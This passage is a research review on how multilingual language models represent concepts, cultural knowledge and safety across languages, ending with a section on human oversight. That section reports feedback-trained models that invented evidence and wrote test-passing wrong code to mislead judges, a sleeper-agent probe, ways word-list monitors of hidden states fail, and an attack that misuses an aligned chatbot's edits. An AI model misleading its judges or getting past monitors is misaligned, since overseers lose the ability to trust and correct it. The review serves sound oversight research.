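| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column covers pairs such as Swedish and Nynorsk. Few answers switched between them at any layer, so those figures are less certain than the others. In Llama 3.1, the first two stages also overlapped somewhat.

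The order matches the one in Llama-2, where language came before concept. The output language was set late here, whereas in Llama-2 it was set to Italian by the middle layers. The two results may still be consistent, because widely used languages in Latin script also switched early in Gemma, and Italian would probably belong to that group.

The researchers interpret the early switch as a default to English. The switch alone doesn't prove this, because the copied states came from prompts for English answers. Stronger evidence is that states from prompts for Chinese or Hindi answers mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24. The English signal also worked without the right content, so at least some of the English in the middle layers seems to be a setting for the language of the answer rather than a finished English translation of the sentence. However, the researchers changed only the last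 token, and a translation could be stored elsewhere.

### Evidence from other methods

Two larger projects reached similar conclusions about shared concepts without the averaging test. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, for Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and for BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language.

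Under the logit lens, the Llama models' middle layers favoured English words when processing Chinese text, while Baichuan-2's favoured Chinese words when processing English text. BLOOM's mostly yielded symbols with no clear meaning. But BLOOM's internal states for translations were still similar, so a model can apparently have a code shared across languages that the lens can't decode into words in any of them.

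Wu and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3 uses this code. They subtracted its hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This English vector made the continuations more positive, roughly as effectively as a vector from Spanish or Chinese words. In Schut and colleagues' experiments, English vectors worked better. The two teams used different prompts and measures, and either result is compatible with a shared code.

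In the second project, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released the year before. They trained another network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as a concept or a language. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested the result by changing those features in Claude itself.

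Their example asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. The researchers could change three parts of the computation separately:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
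- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from an English prompt, and got the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt, and the same answer came out in another language.

The first change shows that even an operation such as finding an opposite can be independent of language, which goes beyond the nouns in the EPFL study. But the change required the synonym features at six times their normal strength, which put the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself.

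Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs with their translations. The two versions shared the most features in the middle layers, and they shared more in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different alphabets. Larger models may therefore depend less on any single language, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

However, the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, which depended more on additional features for the output language. The researchers describe the model as multilingual with English as its default output.

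They caution that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are among the successes. The second network also doesn't imitate attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, though an important step in finding the opposite seems to happen there. The study is therefore better evidence that such mechanisms exist than that they are typical.

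The default to English could come from the training data or from the way these models are built. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) investigated this by training models on different mixtures of English and other languages. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated the mixture. This fits the BLOOM result and suggests that a model doesn't need a dominant language, English or any other, to connect the rest.

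### Reasoning models

There is less evidence about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* found that such models can partly form an answer internally before they write it down. This was clearest in languages with a lot of training data, and the ability grew with model size. The paper also found a similar internal pattern across languages, but it did so by reading hidden states, so this finding lacks the causal support of the patching studies.

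The language in which a model writes its reasoning doesn't reveal how its hidden states represent concepts. A model could write in English while using concepts that it shares across languages, or write in Japanese while its middle layers favour English words. *HealMed* (2026), a study of medical questions, examined a tiny sample of 15 responses per language from the 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1. Nine of the responses to Japanese questions contained visible reasoning, which was mostly in Japanese in seven cases and mostly in English in two. Seven of the responses to Thai questions contained visible reasoning, all of it mostly in English.

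### How far the two accounts still conflict

The English-centred and language-neutral accounts now overlap considerably. Both allow for middle layers in which words from different languages have much in common, followed by layers that produce a word in the required language. The evidence is hard to reconcile with a model that translates every prompt into English text and back or, at least for models trained mainly on English, with one that treats all languages alike. Most of the later findings fit the intermediate position that Wendler and colleagues had suggested, in which concepts are shared across languages but lie closer to English words.

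Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the methods, because the logit lens tends to show the dominant language and averaging can't detect a bias that all the languages share. Counting shared features has a similar weakness, since a feature that responds to "small", "petit" and 小 may still cover the same range of meaning as the English word. Dumas and colleagues themselves suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared concepts.

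Researchers still disagree about whether English affects only how easily the model turns a concept into a word or also which concepts it has. Common nouns such as "book" and "lemon" are a poor test of this because they mean nearly the same thing in every language in the experiments. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

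Family terms would be easier to test. Japanese and Chinese have separate words for an older and a younger brother, while English usually uses "brother" for either. A researcher could copy the state for the Japanese word for "older brother" into a prompt that translates from French into Chinese. If the model reliably chose the Chinese word for "older brother", the shared concept would contain a distinction that the ordinary English word lacks. If it chose between the two Chinese words as if the state meant only "brother", that would be evidence that English had shaped the concept.

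## Local cultural knowledge across languages

Language models give fewer local answers when only the language of a question points to a country than when the question also names the country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) call this the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. West and Wendler are among the co-authors. For example, most pumpkins in Japan are green, but GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answers "green" when the question also mentions Japan.

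### Questions with and without a country

The researchers tested seven models on questions in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali. Each question has two possible answers, one American and one from another country, as in this example:

```
Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?
1. Rakı
2. Whiskey
```

If the question is in Turkish, "rakı" counts as the local answer. In the explicit version, the question is in English and begins with "I live in Turkey". The gap is the difference between the two shares of local answers:

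$$\text{gap} = \text{share}(\text{English, country named}) - \text{share}(\text{local language, no country})$$

For the United States, both versions are in English and differ only in the sentence about the country. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
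| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Larger models mostly had smaller gaps. But outside the last column, both the language and the context change, so a model that is bad at Bengali would also show a gap. That may explain much of Aya's 68-point gap. The last column avoids this problem and still shows large gaps, so the missing context matters by itself.

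Context other than the country's name can also narrow the gap. Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question shrank it considerably. Naming only the language ("I am currently speaking Turkish") worked about as well as naming the country for most models, though not for the two small Llamas. In that experiment, Aya's gap was only 7 points, far below its average in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the individual figures are best read as rough.

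About 60% of the nearly 12,000 questions ask the model to guess the user's name or city. Without context, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Refusing is reasonable, since a Turkish speaker may live in Berlin, but the paper's formula treats a refusal as a wrong answer. Naming the country made less difference on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs. It raised Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers from 74% to 88% on that set, compared with a rise from 47% to 100% on the city questions.

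Gemma 2 9B seems to have no strong default on the English questions without context. It chose the American answer to only 52% of them, and guessing would give 50%, so the gap also doesn't prove that models assume everyone is American. English-speaking countries are more prominent when models write freely. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33.1% of responses to prompts that named no culture were closest to US culture and 26.9% to British culture. *YaPO* (2026) found a substantial localization gap on a new test with fifteen cultural contexts.

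### What naming the country costs

Users could tell a model where they live, but Veselovsky and colleagues found that this makes its writing less varied and more stereotyped. They gave models 24 open-ended tasks, such as writing a recipe for a local dish or inventing a holiday, and collected 30 answers to each. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Naming the country reduced variety only slightly, raising the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

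To measure stereotyping, the researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts by Gemma 2 9B, one with a named country and one without. GPT-4o judged the text with a named country more stereotyped in 13–40% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the other text more stereotyped in about 1% or less. Most of the rest were ties. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a story unrelated to Turkey can hardly contain clichés about Turkey. GPT-4o also judged the texts with a named country more faithful to the culture.

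### Adding a direction to the hidden states

The researchers looked for a way to get local answers without these side effects, and tried steering Gemma 2 9B. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states:

1. Collect the hidden states of the last token for questions that begin with "I live in Turkey" and that the model answers with the Turkish option.
2. Do the same for questions without that sentence, where the model chooses the other option.
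3. Subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector $v$ is the direction in which naming Turkey moves the hidden state.
4. While the model answers a new question, add this vector at one layer to the hidden state of each token it generates.

The last step replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The best results came from layers 21 to 27, usually with a strength of 2. These are roughly the layers at which activation patching had the most effect on whether answers were local.

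The table shows the share of local answers when using vectors from prompts in the local language. Each country's "shared" vector is the average of the other four countries' vectors.

| Country | No context | Shared vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 69% | 79% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 59% | 65% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 69% | 76% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 92% |
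| United States | 52% | 61% | 70% | 88% |

Steering with a country's own vector closed between 30% and 65% of the gap between leaving the country unnamed and naming it. The researchers report results from the best layer and strength for each country, which probably makes steering look somewhat better than it would on new questions. The figures in the 2025 preprint differ slightly, but the overall result is the same.

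The vectors work across languages and tasks. A vector made from English prompts also produced more local answers to questions in other languages. A vector made only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 47% to 90%. On CulturalBench, the increase was only from 74% to 80%, which is within the margin of error.

It is less certain that one direction works for every culture. With two options, the shared vector might only steer the model away from the American answer. The best result for the United States came from *subtracting* the vector, which supports this suspicion. The researchers therefore ran a second test with five options, one from each country. Adding the shared vector raised the share of local answers from 29% to 57% for Russia and from 22% to 37% for the United States. A vector that meant only "not American" would not produce either increase.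 But for France the share rose only from 23% to 29%, and naming the country gave at least 84% for every country. The researchers call their evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

### How good are the steered answers?

Steered texts were almost as varied as texts without context. In French, the similarity score was 0.341 without context, 0.352 with steering and 0.374 when the prompt named the country. GPT-4o judged steered texts less stereotyped than prompted ones in every language but French, and more faithful to the culture in every language but Turkish. Several of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest differences were in English, where steered texts were much less stereotyped, and in Bengali, where they were much more faithful.

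The paper's examples are less favourable. When asked in English for a local dish, the model with the Turkish vector suggested muhammara, which it called a Syrian dip, and with the Russian vector it suggested Ukrainian borscht. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Bangladeshi vector named Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The vectors apparently indicate a region more reliably than a country. Nobody from these cultures rated the texts, and the researchers recommend a study with raters from them.

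Steering also made the model less accurate on other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell 2–4 points from 68.8%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell 8–11 points from 65.1%. Even the American vector lowered both scores. For a user who only wants a correct local answer, naming the country is simpler and works better.

Other studies support the idea that a model stores culture partly separately from language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) found units for different cultures, mostly in the upper layers, and could change them largely without affecting the units for languages. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by breaking hidden states into features.

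### Has English training erased local knowledge?

When the prompt named the country, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer about nine times in ten. This is good evidence against the strong claim that training mainly on English text erases a model's knowledge of other cultures, at least for well-known facts about Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey. Naming the country wouldn't help if that knowledge were gone. The result doesn't cover smaller cultures or knowledge that was never in the training text.

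Knowledge a model learns in one language may also be hard to access in another. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four non-English-speaking cultures and found that cultural knowledge transferred in both directions between English and other widely used languages. For languages with little training text, it transferred mainly from those languages into English. The researchers suggest that knowledge transfers more easily the more often it appears in the training text.

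Local languages also have advantages that an ordinary test score can hide. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. They compared two kinds of questions, general ones and ones about the local culture, each in English and in the local language. For each kind, they estimated how much the model's ability changed with the language, then took the difference:

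$$\text{knowledge gap} = \text{change on local questions} - \text{change on general questions}$$

The change on general questions measures how well the model handles the language itself. For Telugu and Nepali, it was −1.22 on a log-odds scale, so a general question that a model answers correctly half the time in English would drop to about 23%. On local questions the change was only −0.27, which would lower the same 50% to 43%. The difference between the two changes is a knowledge gap of 0.95 in favour of the local language, even though the models still scored lower in it.

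The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. This suggests that a Telugu speaker gets worse answers mainly because the models are weaker in Telugu, not because they lack the knowledge. But translation may account for part of the result. The general questions were translated from English, so any loss in translation would lower scores in the local language. The local questions were translated into English, so any loss there would lower scores in English. Both effects would widen the knowledge gap, although native speakers checked the translations of the local questions.

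These results are compatible with the localization gap because the local questions in *The Masked Advantage* began by naming the country. Once the country is clear, the local language seems to help a model answer correctly. Earlier studies cited in *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) also found that prompts in a culture's main language bring out relevant local knowledge.

### Test answers and everyday norms

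A model can choose the expected answer without knowing how people live. For the question about alcohol, the expected answer is the drink a country is known for, which may not be the one most people there drink, and many people may drink neither. Whoever writes such questions decides what counts as the culture, and in Veselovsky and colleagues' test, some of that work was done by other models. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions about food, traditions and laws, and GPT-4o generated the list of Bangladeshi names. The test also treats Bengali as the language of Bangladesh, although many Bengali speakers live in India. The researchers acknowledge that language and culture don't match this neatly.

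Surveys allow a more direct comparison with what people think. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour with survey answers from those societies. The models made societies look more alike than they are. Repeating the test in local languages for 16 societies recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, but made the estimates only modestly more accurate. The survey itself represents each culture only partly, because most respondents were students.

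### English preferences in other languages

Developers gather much of their preference data in English, but reward models trained on that data can also judge answers in other languages to some extent. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English votes from three online forums and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. The models picked the answer that people had preferred about 62% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a model without this training and 50% for guessing.

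*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports better transfer, using a model already trained on English preferences to score answers in other languages. On average, these scores were more accurate than those of a reward model trained on real multilingual votes. But accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o's ratings of 100 pairs per language, not with speakers of those languages.

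Translated tests have a similar limit. *CroCo* (2026) describes a common benchmark for reward models that translates the same prompts and answers into 23 languages and checks whether the model still picks the better answer. This measures whether a reward model applies the same preferences in Turkish as in English, but not whether Turkish speakers share them. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 72 languages and had 20 people check its reasoning in 12 of them. The reviewers preferred its reasoning, even in languages with very little text that were absent from its training.

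### Safety training in other languages

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also transfers only partly between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone didn't make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that protection often weakens in languages with little training data, and that African languages are especially rare in the tests.

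Safety training can also reduce the usefulness of answers more in other languages than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that look dangerous, using 300 requests in each of six languages. A judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training more often in most of the other languages (Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai) than in English. In a substantial share of cases, users got more needless refusals than in English and also less protection from the safety training.

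The parts of a model that languages share seem to explain some of these differences. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced the internal pathways that refusals depend on. Safety started higher in languages that shared more of these pathways with widely used languages, and fell further in those languages when the researchers switched the shared pathways off. Training focused on the shared pathways let fewer harmful requests through, on average, than the other methods tested.

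## What the findings imply for human oversight

Feedback training rewards a model for answers that judges approve of. If the model can persuade its judges, it may learn to make wrong answers look right. The argument has three steps:

1. Judges reward the answers that convince them.
2. Models can convince people of false things.
3. Training on such judgements therefore rewards convincing errors.

A 2024 experiment supports the conclusion for two hard tasks and judges who had little time. In another experiment, judges did much better because a second model argued the other side. West has worked on a different remedy, training models to reason in a way that weaker partners can follow.

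### The first two premises

The first premise is almost true by definition when a judge can't check an answer. It holds less strongly when the judge can run a program or look up a date, and so may reject even a convincing answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Expertise doesn't always help, since almost all the peer reviewers in the conference experiment missed the planted errors.

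The EPFL debates can't support the second premise because their questions had no agreed right answers. The quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues is better evidence, since Claude lowered people's accuracy when it argued for wrong answers. But the researchers had told Claude to argue for those answers, and an ordinary assistant gets no such instruction. The conclusion therefore also requires evidence that training for approval is enough to make a model's errors more convincing.

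### Feedback training that misled its judges

Wen and colleagues looked for that evidence by putting two small models through ordinary feedback training. People judged the models' work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 judges could read the passage and had three minutes to reach a verdict. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

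For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Judges in a pilot study had also relied on about two simple tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

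| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

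The figures also show where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that judges approved, $E$ the share they misjudged, $C$ the share that were correct, and $W$ the share that were wrong but approved. Both $A$ and $E$ include $W$. The rest of $A$ is the correct outputs that judges approved, and the rest of $E$ is the correct outputs that they rejected, so

$$A + E = C + 2W$$

If $C$ stays the same, $W$ rises by half the combined rise in $A$ and $E$. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so wrong programs account for nearly all of the rise in approval. With Chatbot Arena votes, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the other reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points but total approval rose by only 6.0, so judges also rejected more correct answers than before.

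After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that judges thought of.

The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540), yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

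The time limits probably made the effect larger. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so judges with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming result is based on ten students. A developer who pays experts to check answers thoroughly may see a much weaker effect. But votes on Chatbot Arena come from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each vote, and developers use such votes to evaluate and train models.

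The 2025 and 2026 persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this result, since more persuasive models tended to be less accurate and people were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. But neither study involved training a model on judgements of whether its answers were correct.

### Two advocates instead of one

Judges do better when a second model can contradict the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same reading test as Wen and colleagues but did not show judges the story. Two copies of a model that had read it argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotes appeared in it. For comparison, other judges heard from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

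| Help for the judge | Correct verdicts by people | Correct verdicts by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advocates | 88% | 76% |

Making the models more persuasive made the judge, also a model, more accurate in debates but less accurate when it heard from a single advocate. The researchers did this by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and sending the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this gave the side with the right answer a growing advantage. With a single advocate, it helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

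A model's ability to persuade doesn't by itself make oversight fail. Oversight also depends on whether someone equally skilled has a reason to expose the model's errors. Comparing two answers to collect preference data isn't enough, because neither answer responds to the other.

The human judges' confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Excluding debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. A developer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Letting judges ask the debaters questions didn't improve accuracy.

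Judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the passage and were wrong about half the time after the model was trained, while Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 12% of debates without seeing the story. The gap between these error rates doesn't measure the benefit of debate, because the two studies used different models, time limits and questions. The ten-point difference in the table between judges who heard one advocate and those who heard two is a fairer estimate.

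Debate probably worked so well here because the questions had agreed answers and the evidence was in the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, the side with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. Scientific questions may depend on evidence scattered across many papers, and questions of value may have no agreed answer. The debaters also differed from the judges only in what they had read. A model that reasons better than its judge might win with an argument whose flaw the judge can't understand even after the other side points it out.

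Earlier tests of debate were less encouraging. Khan and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which debates with one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2023 study that found no benefit from debates between models. When people chose wrongly in their own experiment, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by picking weak quotes. Newer models may argue better, but the benefit of debate depends on whether they improve more at defending true answers than at defending false ones. The trend among models from 2023 and early 2024 doesn't guarantee that they will.

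### Reasoning that a weaker partner can continue

Even an honest model is hard to check if nobody can follow its reasoning. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), by West, Ashton Anderson of the University of Toronto, and Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, proposes a practical standard for intelligibility. A model's solution is intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker model can take over at random points without ruining the solution. The paper appeared at EACL, a language-processing conference, in 2026.

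Their method adapts an idea from chess research. The stronger model, or "senior", learns while the weaker "junior" stays the same:

1. Both models receive the same maths problem.
2. They write one solution together. At each new word, a coin toss determines which of them continues, and both see everything written so far.
3. A program checks the final answer.
4. If it is right, training makes the senior more likely to write such a solution. If it is wrong, the researchers discard it.

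The senior can't predict when it will have to hand over, so it does best if the junior can continue from any point. The researchers don't have to define clear writing or tell the senior how the junior differs from it.

They tested this with two versions of Llama-2 7B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The senior had extra training on these problems, solved 39% of them alone, and used a notation that repeats every calculation between double angle brackets. The junior solved 24% and didn't use the notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's answers containing the brackets fell from 99% to zero. When the researchers trained the senior on solutions it had written alone, the share stayed at 99%, so the junior's participation caused the drop.

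The senior's accuracy fell to 33% over those 20 updates and later settled around 30%. Most of this loss seems to come from the simple training method, since accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers penalized failed solutions and gave the junior's words less weight. Accuracy then stayed around 40%, and the brackets still disappeared.

The senior also learned to answer in the junior's language. When neither model had a prompt in English, the senior switched first to English and then to the junior's language. This resembles the English stage in Llama-2's middle layers, but West and colleagues have a simpler explanation: mixed-language solutions confused both models, which then went back to English, and the English solutions succeeded more often.

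The main result is hard to interpret because training was set up to reinforce every word of a successful solution, including those the junior had written. The senior may therefore have dropped the brackets partly because it was directly imitating the junior, whether or not the brackets confused the junior.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), including West and Anderson, removed this problem in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by training the senior only on its own words. The study used Qwen3-4B, a newer model, on competition maths, and the junior was a copy of the senior from before training. In the test, the two models took turns writing one reasoning step each. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

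| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Standard, stopped at the same step as tandem | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Standard, with a strong penalty for departing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained senior did about as well alone as the standard one, and its score barely dropped when it had to share the work. Its 2.3-point lead over the standard senior in shared work is no larger than the standard error of either score, but both were tested on the same problems, so the comparison is more precise than those errors suggest.

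The last column measures how badly the junior predicts the senior's next token, as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the junior gave to the token the senior wrote. A value of 0.129 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.129}$, or 88%, and 0.118 to 89%. The difference is small, and standard training had an even lower value when the researchers stopped it early. But tandem training kept the reasoning fairly predictable while giving up less ability.

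Such methods may matter more for stronger models. Jiao and colleagues cite a report that GPT-6 Astra invented an algebraic shorthand to plan its moves in a set of puzzle games. They also cite evidence that some of the gains from this kind of training come from the places where a model departs most from its earlier behavior. If so, making a frontier model easier to follow could reduce its ability more than it did for a small one.

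Neither study tested whether people could follow the reasoning. The later junior was an earlier version of the senior, which made it an unusually suitable partner. Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handoff doesn't prove understanding, because the junior may correct the senior's errors or solve part of the problem on its own.

Clear reasoning can also be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, wrong answers became more convincing partly because the arguments for them became more consistent. Tandem training avoids rewarding this because a program checks the final answer. If the reward were human approval instead, tandem training could teach a model to write errors that are both easy to follow and convincing. West and colleagues warn that their method might make a model's reasoning more persuasive in contexts where that is undesirable.

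### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2025) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, that aligning a model may also make it easier for people to get it to behave badly. They reason that alignment sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad behaviour, and that a sharper distinction is easier to reverse without changing anything else.

Their first example is steering, the technique that gave Gemma 2 more local answers. If training has cleanly separated biased from neutral answers in a model's hidden states, an attacker who can change those states can find a more precise vector to add. Their second example is prompts that pressure a model into dropping its rules. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a model that more clearly distinguishes bad behavior from good may be easier to push into bad behavior.

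Their third example doesn't require access to the model's internals. The attacker collects politically slanted sentences and asks a well-aligned chatbot to remove the slant. The attacker then reverses the resulting pairs to train a second model to turn neutral sentences into slanted ones. In the column, ChatGPT refuses to rewrite a sentence to justify Russia's attack on Ukraine, but will remove such a justification. The second model can edit everything the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's developer can't prevent this with more alignment training.

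One objection is that a poorly aligned model may write the slanted text on request, without an attack, so making the attacker train an editor is still an improvement. A model can also learn what slanted text looks like from its ordinary training, so less alignment wouldn't necessarily remove the ability. Reversing one behaviour may also have side effects, as steering Gemma 2 towards a country's culture did, though that used a different kind of vector.

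The column contains no measurements, and West and Aydin call for formal and systematic study. Researchers could save one model at several stages of alignment training and attack each version in the same way. The results would count against alignment only if the later versions did more harm under attack than the earlier versions did, both with and without an attack. Showing only that a steering vector works more precisely would support a much weaker claim.

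### What internal readings could add

Reading the same hidden states that an attacker might change could help an overseer. Debate and tandem training both depend on a model's text, which may be misleading if the model is persuasive. Reading hidden states avoids that problem, but the Llama-2 experiments mostly dealt with single words, for which the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

In the 2024 EPFL study *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues gave language models texts that contradicted facts the models had learned in training, then examined the computations behind the answers. They could tell from these computations alone whether an answer was based on the text. This method could help someone check whether a model used the document it cites, but it doesn't show whether the document is true or why the model answered as it did.

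Checking for deception is harder. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. A similar probe had earlier been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such programs when given a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried to improve on that probe, and their version also worked on the sleeper agent. But it did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead judges through feedback training.

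The feedback-trained model may not have intended to mislead the judges. Training can favour convincing errors even if the model never represents them as errors, and the experiment doesn't show that the model knew its programs were wrong. If it didn't know, even a probe that detected every lie would find nothing, and the judges would be just as badly misled. Searching for bad intentions therefore can't replace checking whether answers are correct.

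For models that do have something like an intention, a reliable check would require several things that the single-word experiments lack:

- Examples in which researchers know what the model was trying to do. A word has a dictionary translation, but nobody has a verified record of a model's aims, and the failed probe suggests that deliberately planted behaviour is a poor substitute.
- A way to follow a plan through hundreds or thousands of tokens, since a single step may look harmless.
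- Interventions showing that the state affects what the model does. The patching experiments did this for words such as "book" and "lemon".
- Access to the model's internals, which outside overseers of commercial models usually don't have.

The English bias also creates a risk of false alarms. If a developer applied the logit lens to the middle layers and raised an alarm whenever words such as "deceive" or "hide" ranked highly, the alarm would go off when the model translated a crime novel, because a model can represent deception without planning it.

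A monitor that relies on a word list could also fail to raise an alert when it should, because some models' middle layers favour Japanese or Chinese words. Adding those languages to the list would help, but not with a model like BLOOM, whose middle layers mostly yielded no clear words.

A monitor that seems to work may be the most misleading case. The lens shows the nearest available word, so a concept that English has no word for could appear under an English word with a different meaning. A developer who tested the monitor only on English prompts would probably miss this. The test should include the same tasks in several languages, with both errors that arose in ordinary training and errors that researchers planted.
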